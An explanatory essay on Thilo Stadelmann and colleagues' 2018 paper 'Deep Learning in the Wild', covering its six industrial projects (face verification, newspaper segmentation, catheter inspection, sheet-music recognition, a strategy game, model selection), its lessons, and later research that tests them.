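# Thilo Stadelmann's "Deep Learning in the Wild" and the lessons of applied deep learning

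## The 2018 paper and the problem it addressed

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that tells scratched parts from sound ones, an engineer collects pictures of both instead of writing rules for scratches. The engineer then fits a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, until its answers agree with the labels people gave the pictures. During the 2010s this method became the main approach in image recognition research, and ordinary companies started to want it too. *Deep Learning in the Wild* (2018), by Stadelmann, Amirian and colleagues, reports what happened when a Swiss university and its business partners tried it on six jobs: matching faces to identity documents, cutting newspaper pages into articles, spotting defects in medical balloon catheters, reading sheet music, playing a strategy game, and picking machine-learning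 methods automatically. "In the wild" means in real use, where nobody controls which inputs reach the system.

Thilo Stadelmann, the first author, received his doctorate in computer science from Marburg in 2010. He describes the main task of that research as speaker clustering, which means sorting recorded speech by who is talking without knowing beforehand who the speakers are or how many there are. He then spent two and a half years at the German company TWT, where he worked on software for vehicle development and driver assistance, according to Premium Speakers, an agency that represents him. According to ZHAW's staff page, *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat.*, he joined the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in February 2013 and became director of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence in April 2021. In 2023 he co-founded AlpineAI, a start-up that offers companies a product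 named SwissGPT. He also speaks often in public about what AI can and cannot do, which is one reason to ask how much of what he says is supported by his project experience.

### Where the paper came from

ZHAW's deep learning work began in 2014. In *Beyond ImageNet*, Stadelmann and Dürr (2017) counted more than eleven projects, nine of them with industry participation, lasting 19 months on average and worth over 7 million Swiss francs in total. The group therefore had plenty of experience to draw on when the organisers of ANNPR, a workshop on neural networks for pattern recognition, invited Stadelmann to speak in Siena in September 2018. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) holds the workshop every two years, and its programme lists his talk first on the last morning (IAPR, 2018). ZHAW's publication database lists the paper by Stadelmann and colleagues as invited and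 peer-reviewed. The proceedings, *Artificial Neural Networks in Pattern Recognition* (2018), contain 29 regular papers and two invited ones, out of 35 submissions.

Five of the eleven authors worked at companies. Three were at ARGUS Data Insights, a media-monitoring firm (one of them also had a post at ZHAW), one was at Deep Impact and one at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Their experience matters for the content because people who have to keep a system running know things that rarely reach a research paper. But these five were also writing about their own employers' business.

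The paper's acknowledgements list six grants from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency that replaced the Commission for Technology and Innovation (CTI) on 1 January 2018 (Innosuisse, 2018). Some of the funding predates the change. CTI funded the newspaper project, according to Stadelmann (2018) in *Machine Learning for Pattern Recognition @ ZHAW*, and it also funded the game project. ZHAW's *FarmAI* page lists the game project's budget as 783,633 francs for the 18 months from December 2016 to May 2018, with the games company GIANTS Software as partner. Innosuisse funds joint projects between companies and research institutions, and under its current rules it expects the company to carry 40 to 60% of the total cost, so a business partner has a large financial stake in the work.

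Stadelmann and colleagues say that they drew on "successful" collaborations and picked findings that should transfer to other applications, which affects what a reader can conclude from their cases. They also promise to report what did not work, and they discuss unsolved problems within the projects openly. But the paper includes no project that simply failed, and such projects do exist. Innosuisse's *Impact Assessment* surveyed companies in all fields three years after their projects had ended in 2018, with a 56% response rate. It found that 49% of the innovations had launched, another 29% were close to launch or had a follow-on project, and 22% were inactive. The true share of inactive projects may well be higher, since companies with nothing to show have less reason to respond.

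"Successful" can't mean "finished and on the market" either. In their slides for *Deep Learning in the Wild*, Stadelmann, Amirian and colleagues (2018) marked four of the six cases as work in progress: the catheters, the sheet music, the game and the automatic choice of methods. The paper also omits at least one lukewarm result. In 2017 Stadelmann and Dürr had rated their satisfaction with a project on predicting machine breakdowns as only "medium", because the system caught faults that people can recognise but missed the ones they don't see coming. The omission may be innocent, as the group covered that project the following year in a companion chapter, *Beyond ImageNet* (Stadelmann, Tolkachev and colleagues, 2019).

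"Deep Learning in the Wild" has no failed projects for comparison, so it can't establish that its advice separates success from failure. Failed projects might have followed the same advice. The individual cases provide better evidence because they describe what broke, what the team changed, and what happened next.

### How a network learns, and how engineers test it

One project in the 2017 talk is small enough to illustrate the basic ideas. Stadelmann and Dürr showed a face recogniser that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The recogniser was trained on about 40 images to tell which of six people was in front of the camera.

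A network for this sort of task takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and puts out six numbers, one per person, which add up to one and serve as probabilities. At the start its adjustable numbers, the weights, are more or less random, and so are its answers. Training needs a loss function, a formula that turns each answer into a penalty and so defines what counts as an error. A common choice is

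$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right person. A network that spreads its bets evenly has $p = 1/6$ and a loss of about 1.79. If it gives the right person 90%, the loss drops to about 0.11. For every weight $w$, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

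$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this over the pictures, usually many thousands of times. For images, engineers mostly use a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters, often three by three pixels, across the whole picture. A filter that responds to the edge of an eyebrow therefore works wherever the eyebrow is.

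To test the network, the engineers freeze the weights, show it pictures it wasn't trained on, and count its mistakes. The pictures have to be new because a network with millions of weights can memorise 40 faces without learning anything that applies to a 41st, a failure known as overfitting.

A benchmark is a test of this kind that many research groups share, with a fixed dataset and scoring rule so that anyone can compare methods. The most famous is ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about a million example pictures. In a slide captioned "computers learned to see", Stadelmann and Dürr put the human error rate on it at 5.10%. Microsoft reached 4.95% in February 2015, Google 4.80% five days later, and Microsoft 3.57% by December.

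A benchmark score is an average, so it can hide poor performance on particular categories. Suppose that 36 of the 40 face pictures showed the same person. A network that always named that person would be right 90% of the time but would never recognise any of the other five. This problem is called class imbalance. Some categories are far more common in the data than others, so mistakes on the rare ones add little to the total error that training reduces. Class imbalance is also the simplest illustration of why reliability, which means being right consistently, differs from being right on average.

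Covariate shift is a different problem, in which the inputs a system receives in use differ statistically from its training data, although the right answers haven't changed. The Raspberry Pi project had this problem because the team trained the network indoors and tested it outdoors. The six faces were the same, but daylight changes nearly every pixel. Test scores are a guide to future performance only if the test pictures resemble future ones, and Stadelmann and colleagues note that this is often not true of applications in the field.

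Engineers have some standard ways of getting more out of a small dataset. In data augmentation, they make extra training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by rotating or darkening a picture. Stadelmann and Dürr add that the alterations should resemble distortions that occur in practice. In transfer learning, engineers start with a network already trained on a large, similar task and use the new examples only to adjust it.

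### The laboratory and the project

Google Scholar listed more than 68,000 deep learning articles for 2017, over 180 a day. Stadelmann and colleagues thought these articles offered surprisingly little help to someone facing a new practical problem. Researchers in this very competitive field strive for novelty and better benchmark scores, and usually leave out the "nitty-gritty" of getting a method to work. Newcomers had to piece together those details from preprints, cookbooks, other people's code and some older texts. Stadelmann and colleagues wrote the paper to try to fill that gap.

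"Deep Learning in the Wild" mainly argues that laboratory research and industrial projects start from different places. A laboratory researcher has a learning target, a dataset and a measure of success from the first day, and tries to improve the method. The paper acknowledges that this can be arbitrarily hard, but it is clear what would count as an improvement. A project team in industry has a specific application in mind, but the task is "still unspecified (in formal terms)", so the team has to work out exactly what the network should learn and from which data. The data may be scarce or poor, or may not exist yet.

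In the six-face example, the laboratory exercise is done once the error rate on the test pictures is low. A firm that wants a door to open only for those six people has more work to do. A network with six outputs that always add up to one has no output for "none of them", so it matches even a stranger to a member of staff. It can do this even if its error rate on the original test set is zero. Somebody has to notice the problem, redefine the task, decide whether locking out an employee is worse than letting in a thief, and collect pictures of strangers.

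Stadelmann and colleagues replace the question of whether deep learning works in business with "what does it take to make it work?" The new question is more useful to an engineer, but it assumes that deep learning does work in business. Leaving out the failures makes that easier to assume.

The contrast between universities and companies is probably a bit too clean. Before anyone could compete on ImageNet, somebody had to choose its categories and collect its labels, which is the sort of work that "Deep Learning in the Wild" assigns to industry. The paper's own sheet-music project produced a public dataset that other researchers can use as a benchmark. The difference seems to depend less on whether the work is done at a university or a company than on whether somebody has already fixed the target, the data and the score.

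### Six lessons

One of the lessons below, on loss and reward shaping, needs one more idea. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that says how well things went, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward does the job that the loss function does elsewhere. Stadelmann and colleagues close with six lessons, here in shortened form:

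- Data: acquiring it usually takes much longer than planned, all later success depends on it, and class imbalance and covariate shift are usual.
- Understanding: developers and users both benefit from seeing what a network has learned, and the client's staff need a basic grasp of the method.
- Deployment: a system in use should go on learning from new data, and may need up to dozens of other models around the core one.
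- Loss and reward shaping: very complex tasks usually require a purpose-built loss or reward before a network learns anything useful.
- Simple baselines: an easy, well-understood method shows early on whether a task is feasible, and small steps up from there make failures easier to trace.
- Specialized models: separate models for separate sub-problems beat a single all-in-one model, and an ensemble, several models whose outputs feed one decision, helps where no single method is good enough.

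"Deep Learning in the Wild" identifies the cases that support each lesson, and no lesson draws on all six. The lesson on loss and reward shaping has the most support, with four cases. The lessons on understanding, deployment and specialized models have two each.

Some of the advice is also older than the paper. Stadelmann and Dürr were already recommending simple baselines and a suitable loss function in 2017, based on a partly different set of projects, and they warned that a first model on a completely new task usually does not work. In June 2018, Stadelmann (2018) sorted the lessons in *Report from the Front Lines of Deep Learning* under only three headings: data, robustness and interpretability. To some extent, the advice probably held up as new projects came in, and the team probably also went into those projects expecting to find it confirmed.

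### Do basic and applied research converge?

In their slides for Siena, Stadelmann and colleagues go further than in the printed paper and hypothesise that basic and applied research are converging. They argue that digital innovation now moves so fast that a project needs both the rigour to invent completely new methods and the creativity to deal with a completely new situation, which they see as a reason for the two kinds of research to collaborate. In the paper, they say only that real-world tasks take about as much creativity and knowledge as fundamental ones, and so seem to need similar ways of working. They apparently added the hypothesis late, since Stadelmann (2018) presented nearly the same lessons without it two weeks before Siena, in *Lessons Learned from Deep Learning in Industry*.

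Stadelmann and Dürr estimated in 2017 that a deep learning result took about three months to get from publication into industry, which leaves little time for one group to discover things and another to apply them later. In the sheet-music project, the team applying deep learning ended up designing a new detection method because the existing ones did badly on pages full of tiny symbols.

These projects would suggest a convergence even if none was under way. Innosuisse currently judges applications on scientific novelty as well as economic value, and if CTI used similar criteria, a project without some new science would have had a poor chance of being funded. Publishing alongside a product is also normal among the agency's grantees in every field. According to Innosuisse's *Projects by companies with researchers*, 62% of research partners publish their results in a peer-reviewed journal. A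 better test of the hypothesis would be to look at industrial projects whose backers never asked for research.

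## Face checks, newspaper pages and catheters: putting models into use

Three of the six projects began with tasks that neural networks could already do in a laboratory, or looked likely to: matching two faces, dividing up a newspaper page, and spotting a scratch. Stadelmann and colleagues report mostly on the work surrounding the network in these projects.

### Telling a live face from a picture of one

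The face project aimed to check people's identities remotely. A user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the system estimates the probability that both show the same person. Good matching methods already existed in 2018, but the team needed at least four more modules. One detects the document's orientation, since people photograph a card on a table from any side. Another checks whether the pictures are good enough and shows the user how to improve them. A third recognises what the user is doing, such as taking a selfie or presenting the card, so the software can move to the right step. The fourth is meant to detect fake faces.

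Stadelmann and colleagues considered the fake-face detector both the most important module for a commercial product and the hardest to build. Without it, an attacker could pass as somebody else by holding up their photo. The detector can't rely on blur and grain alone, although a photo of a photo usually loses quality. It has to accept a real customer with an old 640 by 480 webcam and reject an attacker who holds a sharp display in front of a 4K camera, even though the attacker's picture may well be better.

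The team's detector makes three separate estimates and then combines them:

1. Two CNNs examine the picture in small tiles, one CNN for low-resolution pictures and the other for high-resolution ones. The picture keeps its original size, presumably because shrinking it would wipe out the fine texture of paper or a screen.
2. A classifier uses more than 20 measures of image quality. It remains effective when the picture is poor.
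3. A recurrent network, a type that processes a sequence step by step, takes in several video frames if there are any. A real face makes tiny movements of its own, whereas a flat photo only shifts and turns as a whole.

Each method estimates the probability that the face is real. A decision tree, which is a learned series of yes-or-no questions, then uses these probabilities to determine whether it is.

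Researchers had already published test sets of real and fake faces, but the team found them too easy. The sets covered few cameras, places and kinds of lighting, and the picture quality hardly varied, while customers' pictures come from all sorts of devices in all sorts of light. This mismatch is covariate shift again, and attackers make it worse by changing the inputs on purpose, so the team advises updating the models quickly and regularly.

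Stadelmann and colleagues report that the ensemble was much more accurate in experiments than any known single method. They give no figures, such as an error rate or a count of genuine customers turned away. The project is therefore good evidence of how many parts such a product needs, but the ensemble's benefit is much less well supported.

### Tens of thousands of newspaper pages a day

Media-monitoring firms send clients the newspaper articles that interest them, such as those about the client's own company. Each page first has to be cut into articles, and this project involved tens of thousands of pages a day. The group had developed a network that proposes the cuts.

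Some pages contain no ordinary articles, only classified ads, TV listings or share prices. The rules for cutting up such pages are complicated and subjective, and most clients have little use for the results. A simpler classifier, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), removes these pages before they reach the network, which also saves computing time.

The team also found that training separate models for different publishers was more effective. A publisher often uses a similar layout across its newspapers and magazines, while layouts differ a lot between publishers. This approach meant maintaining more models, so the engineers stored them separately from the program code and could replace one without changing the rest. The 2018 lesson on specialized models is based only on this project and the face checker, with no figures given for either.

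The network also needs a threshold, the score above which the software makes a cut. Suppose a page has ten true boundaries between articles. With a low threshold, the software might make 14 cuts, nine of them right. Its precision, the share of its cuts that are right, is 64%, and its recall, the share of true boundaries it finds, is 90%. With a high threshold, it might make only six cuts, all of them right, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. The low threshold splits some articles into pieces, and the high one leaves some neighbouring articles joined. Stadelmann and colleagues call the choice a business decision. It depends on which mistake annoys clients more and which takes staff longer to repair, which can't be determined from the training data.

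The firm's staff were already cutting pages by hand, so their normal work produced good training examples every day. The team wanted staff to correct the network's cuts in the same way and to feed the corrections back into training. In 2018 it had only started to build this, so the lesson that a system in use should go on learning was still partly a plan.

### Catheters: light, labels and rotation

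A balloon catheter goes inside a patient's body, so its maker has to find small scratches, inclusions and bubbles in the balloon. The wall is thin, transparent and shiny, and even expert inspectors sometimes need a microscope. The aim was to build a semi-automatic system that would relieve them of tiring work.

About half of the two-year project went into finding and verifying the right optical setup. The setup mattered because a network can't find a scratch that the camera didn't record. In the team's sample pictures, one setup produces strong reflections, another hardly shows the defect, and a third adds artefacts that aren't on the balloon.

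Labeling was the next difficulty. The camera takes a series of pictures as the balloon turns, and an operator may mark a scratch only in the first one. This is reasonable for a person, who can follow the scratch from picture to picture, but a CNN processes each picture separately. The later pictures show the same scratch labeled as defect-free, so the training data contain contradictory labels for the same defect. In the team's experience, labels improve when everyone involved has a basic understanding of the method.

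Data augmentation could have been fatal in the catheter project, though it nearly always looks harmless. An axial scratch, which runs along the balloon, can make it tear, and the pieces left in the patient's body may be lethal. Radial scratches matter less. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees turns one kind into the other but keeps the label the same, so a network trained on rotated pictures can't learn the difference. Only someone who knew catheters could have told the engineers that the direction of a scratch matters.

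Stadelmann and colleagues also print heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. The team used public X-rays of bones and joints as a stand-in for catheter images, and the network had classified all the printed examples correctly. The maps highlight joints and defects, which the team saw as a reason to trust the network more. That is a weak reason, since a network could classify a few X-rays correctly and still make mistakes on transparent plastic. The paper gives no detection rate for the catheters. The project supports the 2018 lesson on understanding mainly through the people who did the labeling.

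### Defect detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in industrial inspection now often train models only on pictures of good parts, because factories have plenty of those and few of defective ones. The resulting anomaly detector scores each new picture by how much it differs from the good ones. Researchers often measure such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random defective part gets a higher score than a random good part, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

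On MVTec AD, the standard benchmark since 2019, the best models score above 99.9%. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 pictures. It includes several of the difficulties found in the catheter project, such as transparent objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting. The best methods at the time averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they mark defective areas. MVTec, the company behind the benchmark, keeps the answers for part of the test on its own server, which makes it hard to tune a method to them.

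Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, have since improved on the best result of a 2025 competition. Their method doesn't train a network at all. It uses a large existing one to turn patches of good pictures into lists of numbers, stores these, and measures how far each new patch is from its nearest stored neighbours. The score in this competition is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of marked pixels that belong to a defect and $R$ is the share of defect pixels that the method marks.

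| Object | Best 2025 entry | SuperADD, usual light | SuperADD, mixed light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 17.0 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Fabric | 85.0 | 88.5 | 86.1 |
| Fruit jelly | 68.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Rice | 66.3 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Sheet metal | 69.7 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Vial | 44.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Wall plugs | 12.0 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Walnuts | 68.3 | 70.9 | 68.8 |
| Mean | 53.8 | 57.4 | 54.4 |

A badly drawn outline lowers the score even when the method flags the right part, so a mean of 57.4% doesn't imply that the method misses 43% of defective parts. The differences between objects are more informative. The method scored 20 points higher than the 2025 entry on the transparent vial, probably the nearest thing here to a catheter balloon, but 14 points lower on sheet metal. Roming and colleagues report that their method often misses very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal.

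On average, the best methods now cope fairly well with changes in lighting. SuperADD loses three points under mixed lighting, whereas an older method lost 51.1% of its score on a different measure, according to *SuperAD* (2025). But the effect is hard to predict, so spending a year on optics still seems reasonable. When *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) separated the lighting conditions, overexposure raised one model's AUROC by 0.7 points and another change lowered it by 6.7.

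Tests on factory data also show a weakness in the usual way of scoring detectors. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on real parts with more than 20 types of defect. They set each detector's threshold so that it missed only 2% of the defective parts, then measured what share of the good parts it cleared. The detector with the best AUROC, 88.0%, cleared only 16.5% of them. No detector cleared more than 27.6%, so inspectors would still have to check nearly three quarters of the good parts.

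The same study is relevant to the catheter labels. Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4% of the good training pictures with defective ones, and the AUROC of PatchCore, a widely used detector, fell from 89.2% to 87.3%. With 16% replaced, it fell to 84.7%, and that of a less robust detector fell from 80.4% to 68.8%. So a few wrong labels do limited damage, but a habit such as marking only the first picture in each series could do a lot. Here too, random rotation made some results worse, so the team switched it off for one model, according to the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025).

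Results are worse still when the objects vary. In *Kaputt* (2025), which includes items with printed holes and natural creases, no anomaly detector or vision-language model scored above 56.96%, which is not much better than guessing.

Inspection can work well on one product under controlled conditions. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, built a system for strips of plastic medicine vials, using the same optics and handling in the laboratory as on the machine. It classified about 96% of 261 test strips correctly, counting a strip as correct if the system got it right in at least seven of ten runs. They left out horizontal flips and large rotations because these could create unrealistic patterns, much as the catheter team had to. The client required the machine to match its human inspectors,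 but the paper doesn't give the inspectors' score or compare the system with other methods. A machine builder, Bonfiglioli Engineering, supplied the data and funded the first author's doctorate.

### Inspectors and their corrections

*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, independently supports the 2018 advice on data and deployment. It compared 19 anomaly detectors on 1,224 pictures of shiny metal parts, and no detector was best in every case. One scored 0.86 out of 1 on pictures with one colour profile and 0.17 on pictures with another, although some test sets had as few as ten defective parts, so individual scores are uncertain.

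The Los Alamos team suspected problems in its training data, so it ran all 19 detectors on the supposedly good training pictures and picked out those that at least six had flagged. Without these pictures, PatchCore's score rose from 0.50 to 0.76 on one colour profile but fell on the other two. The researchers concluded that flagged pictures should be reviewed selectively rather than all removed. Their inspection tool suggests defects and leaves the decision to the inspector. It was still in initial testing, and they had not yet measured whether it saves time.

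The newspaper team planned to learn from corrections, and factories could do the same. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) proposes a way to use operators' corrections without retraining the model, since few factories have staff who could retrain it. Carpet makers need something like this because new yarn lots and dye batches keep changing what a normal carpet looks like. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the examples of good carpet on a schedule and having inspectors judge flagged cases instead of scanning every metre.

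Some outside evidence also supports adding specialized models around a central one. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a second classifier, used only to filter out false alarms, raised a detector's $F_1$ from 46% to 78%. It adds that a filter that is too aggressive may also remove real defects.

### A support desk in 2026

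*From POC to production* (Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2018 paper, returns to these questions. ("POC" stands for proof of concept.) It describes a system the team built to send customers' support requests to the right department of a firm in the banking sector. They had about 12,000 old tickets in 78 categories. The largest category had more than 1,400 tickets, and about half the categories had fewer than 100. The team trained the system on 80% of the tickets and tested it on the rest.

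They began with transformers, the type of network that large language models use. The better of two reached 75.9% accuracy after roughly 12 hours of training on a graphics processor. In pre-production tests, its confidence scores were unreliable and it handled changes in the tickets over time poorly. It also got only 88% of payment tickets right, even though a plain text search for "pain" identifies them almost perfectly, because the word appears in the names of certain payment messages in a banking standard.

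The team then tried TF-IDF, a much older approach that counts short strings of characters in each ticket and gives more weight to strings that are rare across all tickets. They used these weighted counts to train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws boundaries between categories. It reached 78.1% after 17 seconds of training on an ordinary processor.

Building a useful ensemble was harder than the 2018 lesson might suggest. Averaging the models' probabilities made the results worse, and when the team optimised the weights, the SVM received all the weight. A re-ranking method worked better. The SVM proposes five departments, a second simple classifier proposes three, and a small model chooses among them. This raised accuracy to 79.6%, or about 36 more tickets classified correctly out of some 2,400.

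The ensemble's larger benefit was in knowing when to hand a ticket to a person. If a system is 90% confident about each of 100 tickets and gets 80 right, its confidence is off by ten percentage points. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of tickets with similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one such group, $N$ is the total number of tickets, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The ensemble had an error of 0.036, against 0.34 for the SVM alone. With an error that small, the firm could route the confident cases automatically and leave the rest to staff.

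On about 2,000 tickets from a later six-month period, the ensemble's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.0%. Tuggener and colleagues don't report the transformers' accuracy on these tickets or their calibration error, so readers can't check two of the three reasons for dropping the transformers. The SVM's own confidence was also very unreliable. All the accuracy figures come from stored tickets at a single organisation, with no results from live use.

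The team used a large language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to strip greetings and other padding from the tickets. The SVM's accuracy fell to 75.2% on the cleaned text, apparently because the cleaning also removed useful information, and rose to 79.0% when the SVM had both the original and cleaned text. The team didn't test a language model for routing the tickets, although this was an obvious alternative by 2026.

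Some of this advice was already old in 2018. Tuggener and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Sculley and co-authors, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, on the problems that build up around a model after it goes into use. Experience didn't make the advice easy to follow. In 2018, Stadelmann and colleagues recommended trying a simple baseline early, but the 2026 team says it tried transformers first, as the "natural starting point", and turned to the 17-second method only after the transformers ran into trouble.

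## Sheet music, a strategy game and model selection: getting models to learn

In the other three projects, learning caused most of the trouble. A leading object detector didn't find a single symbol on a page of music. In the strategy game, a program could play for a long time without scoring a point. The last project dealt with choosing which method to train.

### Making 300,000 pages of music

Optical music recognition turns an image of sheet music into a structured file that software can process. Stadelmann and colleagues estimated that the error rate of existing products was about ten times what professional transcription allows. They wanted a network to find and identify every symbol on a page, and the open-source program Audiveris to reconstruct the music from those symbols.

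No large labeled collection existed, and labeling by hand was not feasible, so the team spent a year making one. Users of the MuseScore website had already entered a great deal of music in digital form. The team modified LilyPond, a typesetting program, to record where it drew each symbol, then used it to render these files, so the images came with labels. *DeepScores* (Tuggener, Elezi and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting collection of about 300,000 pages and 80 million symbols in 123 classes. An average page has 243 symbols and the fullest has 7,664.

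A modest CNN classified musical symbols in small cut-out pictures with 98% accuracy, averaged over the classes. Finding the symbols on a full page was much harder. Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, found nothing, even after the team set it to look for smaller objects. Researchers had developed such detectors on photographs with a few large objects. A musical symbol's meaning can also depend on its position, since a dot above a note shortens the note and a dot beside it lengthens it.

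### Why weighting the rare symbols didn't work

Black noteheads make up over 55% of all symbols in DeepScores, and the ten most common classes make up over 85%. Stadelmann and colleagues report that one class occurs only once, although the dataset paper gives a minimum of 18 occurrences per class. Rare symbols are often important in the pieces that use them, so the team couldn't drop them.

A common remedy for class imbalance is to weight each class in the loss by the inverse of its frequency. This can go badly wrong when the imbalance is as large as in the dataset paper, which reports 44 million noteheads and 18 examples of the rarest symbol. One example of that symbol then counts as much as 2.4 million noteheads. An average page has about 134 noteheads, so if the network is equally wrong about every symbol, one rare symbol affects the training update about 18,000 times as much as all the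 noteheads on its page together.

A step size that suits ordinary pages would then change the weights far too much whenever the rare symbol appeared, which is on at most 18 pages in 300,000. If the step size were small enough for those pages, the network would learn almost nothing from the others. Optimisers that adapt their step size reduce the excessive updates, but they don't make the symbol appear more often.

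Elezi, Tuggener and colleagues (2018), in *DeepScores and Deep Watershed Detection*, report that they tried a weighted loss "to no avail". They conjecture that it failed because of numerical instability and a signal too sparse to survive the noise of training.

The team's next idea was to paste rare symbols into the pages:

- If a rare symbol occurred at least 300 times, the team cut it out together with its surroundings.
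- If it was rarer, they put it in place of a similar but more common symbol and cut out the result.
- If no similar symbol existed, a program composed music that contained it.

The team added 12 of these cut-outs to the top margin of every training page, so each of the 123 classes would appear about once every ten pages on average. Early results improved, but the team still thought the network was likely to overfit to the rarest symbols.

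### A detector for tiny objects

The team also designed a new detector, which Tuggener, Elezi and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Watershed Detector for Music Object Recognition*, describe in full. Its network has three outputs for each pixel. One is an "energy" that peaks at the centre of each symbol. For a pixel at distance $d$ from the nearest centre, the target is

$$M = \max\left(0,\; E_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{d}{r}\right)\right)$$

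where $E_{\max}$ is the height of the peak and $r$ its radius. The map is therefore flat apart from a small cone on each symbol. The software cuts it at a fixed height and counts each patch above the cut as one symbol. The other two outputs give the symbol's class and the width and height of the box around it. The pixels in a patch vote on the class, and the software averages their box sizes. This design doesn't have to propose and check a region for every symbol, so crowded pages are less of a problem.

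The combined loss adds up the errors of the three outputs:

$$L = w_1\frac{L_e}{v_e} + w_2\frac{L_c}{v_c} + w_3\frac{L_b}{v_b}$$

Here $e$, $c$ and $b$ stand for energy, class and box, the $w$ are fixed weights, and each $v$ is a running average of the loss above it, which keeps the three losses on a similar scale. Training directly on this sum was unstable. The team therefore trained the network on each task separately, but the energy output got worse while the network was learning the other two. They then retrained the energy output on its own before training on the sum for a few thousand steps.

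Average precision, the usual measure of a detector, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, often by at least 50%. On rendered pages, the new detector scored 0.86 for black noteheads and 0.47 for its twentieth-best class, but almost zero for most rare classes. These results predate the use of pasted symbols. The error on rare symbols rose late in training, as if the network were losing what it had learned about them.

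### From clean pages to old paper

Customers would scan real paper, so the project also faced covariate shift. The team printed several hundred DeepScores pages on different printers and papers, scanned or photographed them, and aligned the images with the originals so the original labels still applied. The first detector trained on these pages found nothing on the test pages, although its training loss had settled. Elezi and colleagues suspected severe overfitting. Adding a penalty on large weights and training more carefully gave promising results.

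The September 2018 slides by Stadelmann and colleagues report a much bigger success, with mean average precision (the average over all classes) rising from 16% to 73%, and from 24.8% to 47.5% under a second evaluation method. Neither pair is a clean before-and-after comparison. According to the slides, the 16% comes from purely synthetic data and the 73% from a more challenging real-world set. The slides cite the short paper by Elezi and colleagues, which contains no such figures.

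The second pair seems to compare two different detectors. Elezi (2020), in the thesis *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks*, lists 24.8% as the score of another team's detector on synthetic pages. The Deep Watershed Detector scored 47.3% on scans and 41.4% on synthetic pages, so the like-for-like gain is 16.6 percentage points, which is still large. The scans in the thesis were of the team's own printouts, not old, worn editions.

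A proper test on old paper came six years later with *Real World Music Object Recognition* (Tuggener, Emberger and colleagues, 2024). The team hand-labeled 12,553 symbols on 12 stained, folded or crooked pages from a public online library. They tried several ways of preparing an existing detector, S2A-Net, for such pages. The table gives mean average precision in percent. The required overlap between predicted and labeled symbols is only 25% because the symbols are so small.

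| Training | Rendered pages | Real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered pages only | 87.6 | 36.0 |
| Adversarial adaptation | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Synthetic wear | 86.0 | 56.5 |
| Synthetic wear, then full pages | 83.3 | 73.7 |

The team created the synthetic wear by collecting 51 blank pages from old books and laying the rendered music over them, keeping the darker pixel at each point. It also blurred and rotated some of the pictures. The last row adds a round of training on whole pages, because a network trained on cut-outs would report noteheads in the corner of a page. Adversarial adaptation uses unlabeled scans. A second network classifies pages as rendered or scanned based on the detector's internal numbers, and training adjusts the detector until the second network can't distinguish them.

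The gain is impressive, but 12 pages is a small sample, and they contain only 61 of the 136 classes in the dataset's second version. The evaluation also left out classes for which a model made no "positive prediction", which could mean no correct detection or no detection at all. Either way, the evaluation is lenient on the rare symbols that caused so much trouble in 2018.

The business partner, ScorePad, needed 3.5 minutes per page with the new system, including human correction, compared with 11 minutes with the 2018 detector and about 40 for fully manual transcription. The 3.5 minutes were for medium-quality pages and the 11 for high-quality ones, so the comparison, if anything, understates the improvement. But Tuggener and colleagues don't say how many pages they timed.

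The purpose-built detector has held up less well than the dataset. In the same paper, on clean pages at 50% overlap, the Deep Watershed Detector scored 50.3%, Faster R-CNN 79.9% and S2A-Net 89.3%. Faster R-CNN, the standard detector that had found nothing in 2018, now beat the custom one by almost 30 points. The dataset paper had left this possibility open, since its authors weren't sure whether more tuning would help. The 2018 lesson that complex tasks usually need a purpose-built loss looks weaker in hindsight, because it draws partly on this case. Some of the staged training solved problems that the custom design had introduced.

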